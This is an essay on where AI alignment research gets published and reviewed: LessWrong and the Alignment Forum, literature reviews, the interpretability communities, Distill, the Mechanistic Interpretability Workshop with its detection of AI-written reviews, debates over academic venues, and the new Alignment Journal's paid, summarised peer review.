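A method can spread like this because other people can test whether it works. An argument in a post can't be tested that way, and academics can find it awkward to cite. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, someone writing a dissertation asked for help justifying references to the site. One reply compared them to citing a company's white paper, which scholars may use as a source without treating it as reviewed research.

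### Posts in literature reviews

Systematic reviews can easily miss forum research because they follow fixed rules about where to search. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers to find out what AI safety research covers. In November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers to catch important preprints. They named the omission of forum posts as a limitation, calling LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "central platforms" for certain communities, and wrote that a truly comprehensive study would also analyse these sites' content.

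This omission probably affected their picture of the field. They concluded that AI safety is a broad subject that extends ordinary engineering concerns and should not be viewed mainly in terms of existential risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI system would let people correct it, which forum users have discussed for years. Including the forum would probably change these proportions, though it would not refute the claim that the field is broad.

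An arXiv version gives a post a chance of getting into such a review, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could find preprints by following citations. It would not have gotten a post into Roytburg and Miller's own study, which measured how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. They used 6,442 conference papers and left out arXiv preprints, partly because these had not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same work twice.

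Reviewers who want to include posts have to decide which ones are research and then collect their citation details. One AI safety bibliography had 358 web items by about the end of 2020, including 106 from the Alignment Forum and 38 from LessWrong. Its compilers said machine-readable citations would be extremely helpful if they tried to cover blog posts comprehensively.

### Two interpretability communities

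Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that studied similar questions but published in different places. Researchers in natural-language processing, which builds and studies software for human language, were already studying the internals of language models by 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018. A separate community later formed around "mechanistic interpretability", which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Many of its members came from outside natural-language processing, and often took up the work because they thought advanced AI could threaten humanity.

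Until mid-2023, this newer community shared most of its research in online chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on blogs and forums, including LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It rarely used arXiv or academic venues, and some people argued against publishing at all because the findings might help developers build more dangerous systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many in the older group therefore did not know the newer one was growing. The newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

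As a result, people rediscovered existing methods and credited the wrong work. For example, Nanda's popular guide to the field attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In activation patching, researchers replace some of a model's internal numbers with those from another run to see which ones affect the output.

Culture as well as publishing habits separated the newer researchers from the older group. The newer approach began in image recognition, where it did differ from the dominant methods, and its supporters kept their own culture when they moved to language models. When they started publishing at academic conferences, the older group complained publicly that their papers ignored years of earlier work. Turning forum research into papers made it more visible to academics but did not make its authors more familiar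 with existing academic work. The ACL, the main association for language research, had also discouraged contact with a preprint policy that put some of the newer researchers off its conferences. It had removed this obstacle by the time Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024.

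## How the forum compares with Distill, workshops and a journal

Researchers who want more than the forum's votes and comments can send their work elsewhere. Distill, a peer-reviewed web journal for clear, often interactive articles on machine learning, took submissions until 2021. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is held alongside large machine-learning conferences. The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, pays its reviewers.

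| | Alignment Forum | Distill | Interpretability workshop | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Members and administrators | Volunteer editors | Programme chairs and area chairs | Senior editors |
| Who reviews | Anyone who votes or comments, after publication | Referees, through a public tracker | A new pool of reviewers for each edition | Paid experts, anonymous until acceptance |
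| Speed | Immediate for members, up to three days for others | Depended on volunteers' time | One deadline for each edition | Rolling, with about four weeks for a first report |
| Format | Web post | Interactive web article | PDF and poster | PDF, with web pages planned |
| Permanence | Authors can keep editing | Permanent article with a public history | Authors can revise the paper and publish it elsewhere | Fixed version of record |
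| Career value | Reputation among alignment researchers | A peer-reviewed publication | A minor credit | A peer-reviewed publication in an unproven journal |

### Distill

Distill's articles ran in the browser, so an author could let readers change a number and see the effect. Distill published Gabriel Goh's interactive explanation of momentum, a common way of speeding up a model's training, and a discussion in which researchers responded to a disputed paper.

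Each Distill article had its own repository on GitHub, a site for storing code and tracking changes to it. Referees reviewed the article in the repository's issue tracker, which programmers normally use to report bugs. In a progress report, Distill (2018) argued that this gave readers a clearer view of how an article reached publication. Forum readers rarely get such a view, because authors collect so much of their feedback in private drafts. Distill was also much more selective than the forum. In its guide for authors, it explained that it had to reject many articles, including good ones that other venues might publish, to be respected as a venue for unusual work.

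In 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break, which later became indefinite. They wrote that running a journal created a lot of friction and kept them from the parts of scientific publishing that excited them. They were all volunteers and were struggling with burnout. They had also become less sure that a journal made sense when they could encourage authors to publish their own work, as Anthropic's interpretability team now does on its own site.

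One outside commenter thought a journal like this needed at least two full-time editors to manage and train people while preserving the project's vision. They added that Distill's bottleneck was highly skilled work that also needed an eye for design. They found it hard to believe that a draft took 50 hours of senior people's time, but trusted Distill's staff, who had said so.

Distill needed experts to review its papers, as any journal does, but its articles also needed a great deal of editing and design. Its closure is therefore not good evidence that combining web publishing with peer review has to take so much work. The founders of the Alignment Journal concluded from Distill only that interactive articles are a lot of work for a modest benefit, and they do not plan to support them. Referees will read an ordinary PDF, and nobody will spend time on web formatting until the journal has accepted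 the paper.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has met three times, at the conferences ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in 2026. Submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801, with only seven months between the last two workshops. The 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters, so the organisers added virtual posters for other papers that met their standard.

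The organisers are specialists in interpretability, but they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Before sending papers to reviewers, they ran automatic checks for AI-written abstracts and made-up references, then looked at every flagged paper themselves. They desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated citations. Many other low-effort papers got through, and reviewers complained about having to read them.

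Afterwards, the organisers ran every paper and review through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram scores text in chunks, and the organisers flagged each chunk that scored above 0.75. It classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. In 2026, half of the reviews had at least one flagged chunk, and 17% were flagged in full. If the fully flagged reviews were assigned to papers at random, a paper with three reviews would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one.

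The 17% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many reviewers skipped the reading. The detector only measures style, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely and asked a model to write up their notes, perhaps because English is not their first language, from one who gave the model the whole job. Most reviews are also only a few chunks long, so one misjudged chunk can change the result. Detectors can miss model use too, as LessWrong's did when it missed the model's part in Nanda's posts.

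The reviews flagged as AI-written are still worrying because they came to different conclusions from those that read as human. The organisers found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both kinds of review. On average, the flagged review rated the paper 1.38 points higher. The sample is small, but the gap is large given that average ratings for such papers were between 3 and 4.

The workshop's final decisions seem more reliable than its worst reviews. Papers that read as heavily AI-written had a much lower acceptance rate. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the organisers chose as the best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. A funder or employer can reasonably give some weight to a spotlight. Acceptance alone is much weaker evidence that an expert has checked the work, especially now that an accepted paper may get only a virtual poster.

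The organisers suggested publishing every submission under its authors' names after review, including the rejected ones, so that people who submit careless work would get a reputation for it. The conference ICLR already does this. The forum has always had a similar incentive, since a post appears under its author's username before anyone has judged it, though a pseudonymous author has less to lose. Another approach is to limit how many papers each person can submit. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* did this after its single-author submissions rose 13-fold in one year, limiting people who write alone to two papers a year, or four if they also review or edit. At the workshop, single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author on six papers.

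### Whether to write for academic venues

In 2023 David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, argued that alignment researchers outside universities should write up their work properly and try to publish it in machine-learning venues. Several of them had told him, when he suggested this, that they could simply talk to each other and already worked with everyone they wanted to reach. Krueger replied that they did not know everyone who could help. He said machine-learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety, and some had useful expertise, but they were more likely to read work in a familiar format.

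Commenters backed this up from experience. One had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some of them assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, and others said they couldn't judge the work because it had too little connection to code and mathematics. A researcher who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning often found LessWrong posts even harder to understand than academic papers.

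Krueger also thought that academic publishing would expose alignment research to more competition. He said authors who stay out of it have a "moat", because newcomers have to talk to them and nobody more skilled criticises their work or makes it obsolete. He called this a cynical thought and said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. One commenter objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post and read it for free, unlike articles in many journals. Another pointed out that authors who publish only on LessWrong are more vulnerable to having their ideas stolen. Krueger's point holds only in the weaker form that a post faces no competition if the people who could improve on it never read it.

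The people Krueger spoke to eventually conceded that academic papers might be worthwhile, but said they didn't know how to write them and were too busy to learn. He took this as a sign that researchers publish too little because nothing rewards them for it, and suggested that funders make grants conditional on "legible outputs".

Steven Byrnes, whose series on brain-like AI had been rejected by arXiv, objected to such a general rule. He argued that getting results into a conference would halve the research some people did and shared with other alignment researchers, or cut it by much more if it changed what they worked on. Academics like Krueger would keep explaining alignment to their colleagues anyway, he said, and good ideas would spread through them. Byrnes had published no peer-reviewed papers on his alignment work in two years, but he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew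 his ideas than if he had spent that time writing papers for them. He read their papers closely and talked to them. Some told him he might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to have read one of their papers in detail.

Another researcher, who regularly wrote for both forums and peer-reviewed outlets, thought this was the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good, since the author does most of the work and other people get most of the benefit. Authors who weigh that work only against their own benefit will therefore publish too little. This researcher also thought that referees would quickly demolish a lot of forum work because the author had unknowingly repeated earlier research or had not thought the work through.

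The public-good argument is right about authors' incentives, but it doesn't rebut Byrnes, who also considered what the field loses. Research is a public good too, and time spent on a paper may deprive everyone of the author's next result. Byrnes added that jobs and grants already reward publication more than real progress. Which side is right probably depends on the work. Nanda's grokking post reported an experiment that suited a conference, and it improved in revision. A long theoretical series that crosses several disciplines would take more effort to turn into papers and would have fewer obvious readers at a machine-learning conference. The researcher who disagreed with Byrnes suggested starting with arXiv, which takes much less work than a conference but gives authors less feedback.

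A small pilot study offers some evidence about what machine-learning researchers like to read. Its organisers approached randomly selected authors from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and about 28 took part. Each read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical material that machine-learning researchers had written for their own field. A series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Participants often disliked philosophical approaches and wanted empirical evidence.

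The study tested individual texts and talks, not publication venues. Participants also received them in a set order, which may have affected the ratings. But Steinhardt's series consisted of blog posts, so these readers were evidently willing to read blogs. The results support Krueger's advice about writing for machine-learning researchers more than his advice about where to publish.

### The Alignment Journal

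The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, aims to give alignment research formal review without the usual delays. Its founders say that online posts get uneven expert review, that workshops filter papers poorly, and that conferences have rushed reviewers and focus too much on short-term performance. In *An Alignment Journal*, they gave priority to work that needs stricter review than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted at a machine-learning conference, for instance because it does not improve a score on a popular benchmark.

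They chose a journal over a conference so that they could publish all year and recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of the Reinforcement Learning Conference, made a similar choice in October 2026, when it replaced its single yearly deadline with rolling submissions. Under the yearly deadline, the organisers had to assign all the reviewers at once and ended up choosing people who were available but not necessarily expert.

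#### Paying reviewers

The journal's founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Under one schedule they proposed, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and double that for an excellent report. Each week ahead of a four-week deadline would add $100. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered one week early, would earn $600. Some experts, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, cannot take the money, so the journal intends to let them direct it to a charity.

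The founders had tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, and offered one reviewer per paper another $100 for a public summary. With an average of 2.5 reviews, this came to about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or asked participants for feedback. They also could not separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline, so the trial shows that the scheme is workable but not that payment improves reviews.

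At the 2021 rate of about two posts a day, reviewing every forum post on the ODYSSEY terms would cost around $620,000 a year. Finding experts to write the more than 1,800 reviews would probably be harder than raising the money.

#### Publishing what reviewers thought

The public summaries may be more useful to readers than the payments. The journal first called them reviewer abstracts and now calls them review summaries. A referee's report normally stays private, and readers learn only that a journal accepted the paper. At this journal, one reviewer writes a few paragraphs on the paper's contributions, its weaknesses and who should read it. The ODYSSEY instructions told reviewers to describe a specific deficiency instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. Authors can ask for changes and can withdraw the paper if they cannot accept the final wording.

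Abram Demski, whose forum post Jérémy Perret had reviewed in the 2021 experiment, wrote one of the ODYSSEY papers. It is about when an agent that follows a particular theory of rational choice would have no reason to rewrite itself to follow another. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed, because the paper mainly clarifies concepts. He recommended it to people interested in that theory or in how to compare such theories. A forum reader would normally have to piece together this assessment from a comment thread, if anyone had posted it there.

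Reviewers remain anonymous while they discuss a paper, and under the founders' plan the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper. The founders hope this will let reviewers be frank and still get credit for their work. The plan gives less protection against an unfair rejection, since reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous.

#### What it will publish

The Alignment Journal's scope is much narrower than the forum's. Under its statement of scope, papers should make claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems and precise conceptual arguments qualify. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and they consider whether a paper is correct, improves understanding of intelligent systems, and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They also want more negative results.

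Editors will normally desk-reject benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and reports of findings about a model's internals that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They are also unlikely to review work on AI governance for now. Google DeepMind's short note on where Gemini's safety properties come from would probably not qualify, although other researchers want to hear about results like this quickly.

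Authors must first put a non-anonymous preprint on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. A forum post does not meet this requirement. The journal makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate repository does not allow, such as the surveys and position papers that arXiv now refuses until they have passed peer review. Authors could post these on arXiv after the journal accepts them, if arXiv recognises the journal's review.

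The journal's rules on AI use are looser than LessWrong's. Authors and reviewers may use language models freely but remain responsible for the result. The founders also plan to give reviewers an AI-generated report on each paper, probably only after they have posted their own, to avoid steering the discussion.

For an academic career, the journal should count for more than a forum post, because it offers peer review, permanent identifiers and a fixed version of record. But the journal is archival, so an author who publishes there cannot later submit the same paper to a better-known conference. Until the journal has a track record, that is a real sacrifice for a junior researcher. Its advisers may help reassure people. They include Paul Christiano, who originated the technique of training AI systems on human feedback while at OpenAI, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who works on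 safety at OpenAI.

Open submissions began on schedule, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced them in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026. That day the journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published ones. Three were theoretical, including one on when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if none of the reviewers is individually aligned. The fourth was a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total, and the journal had found three. Anyone could volunteer for the remaining places through the site.
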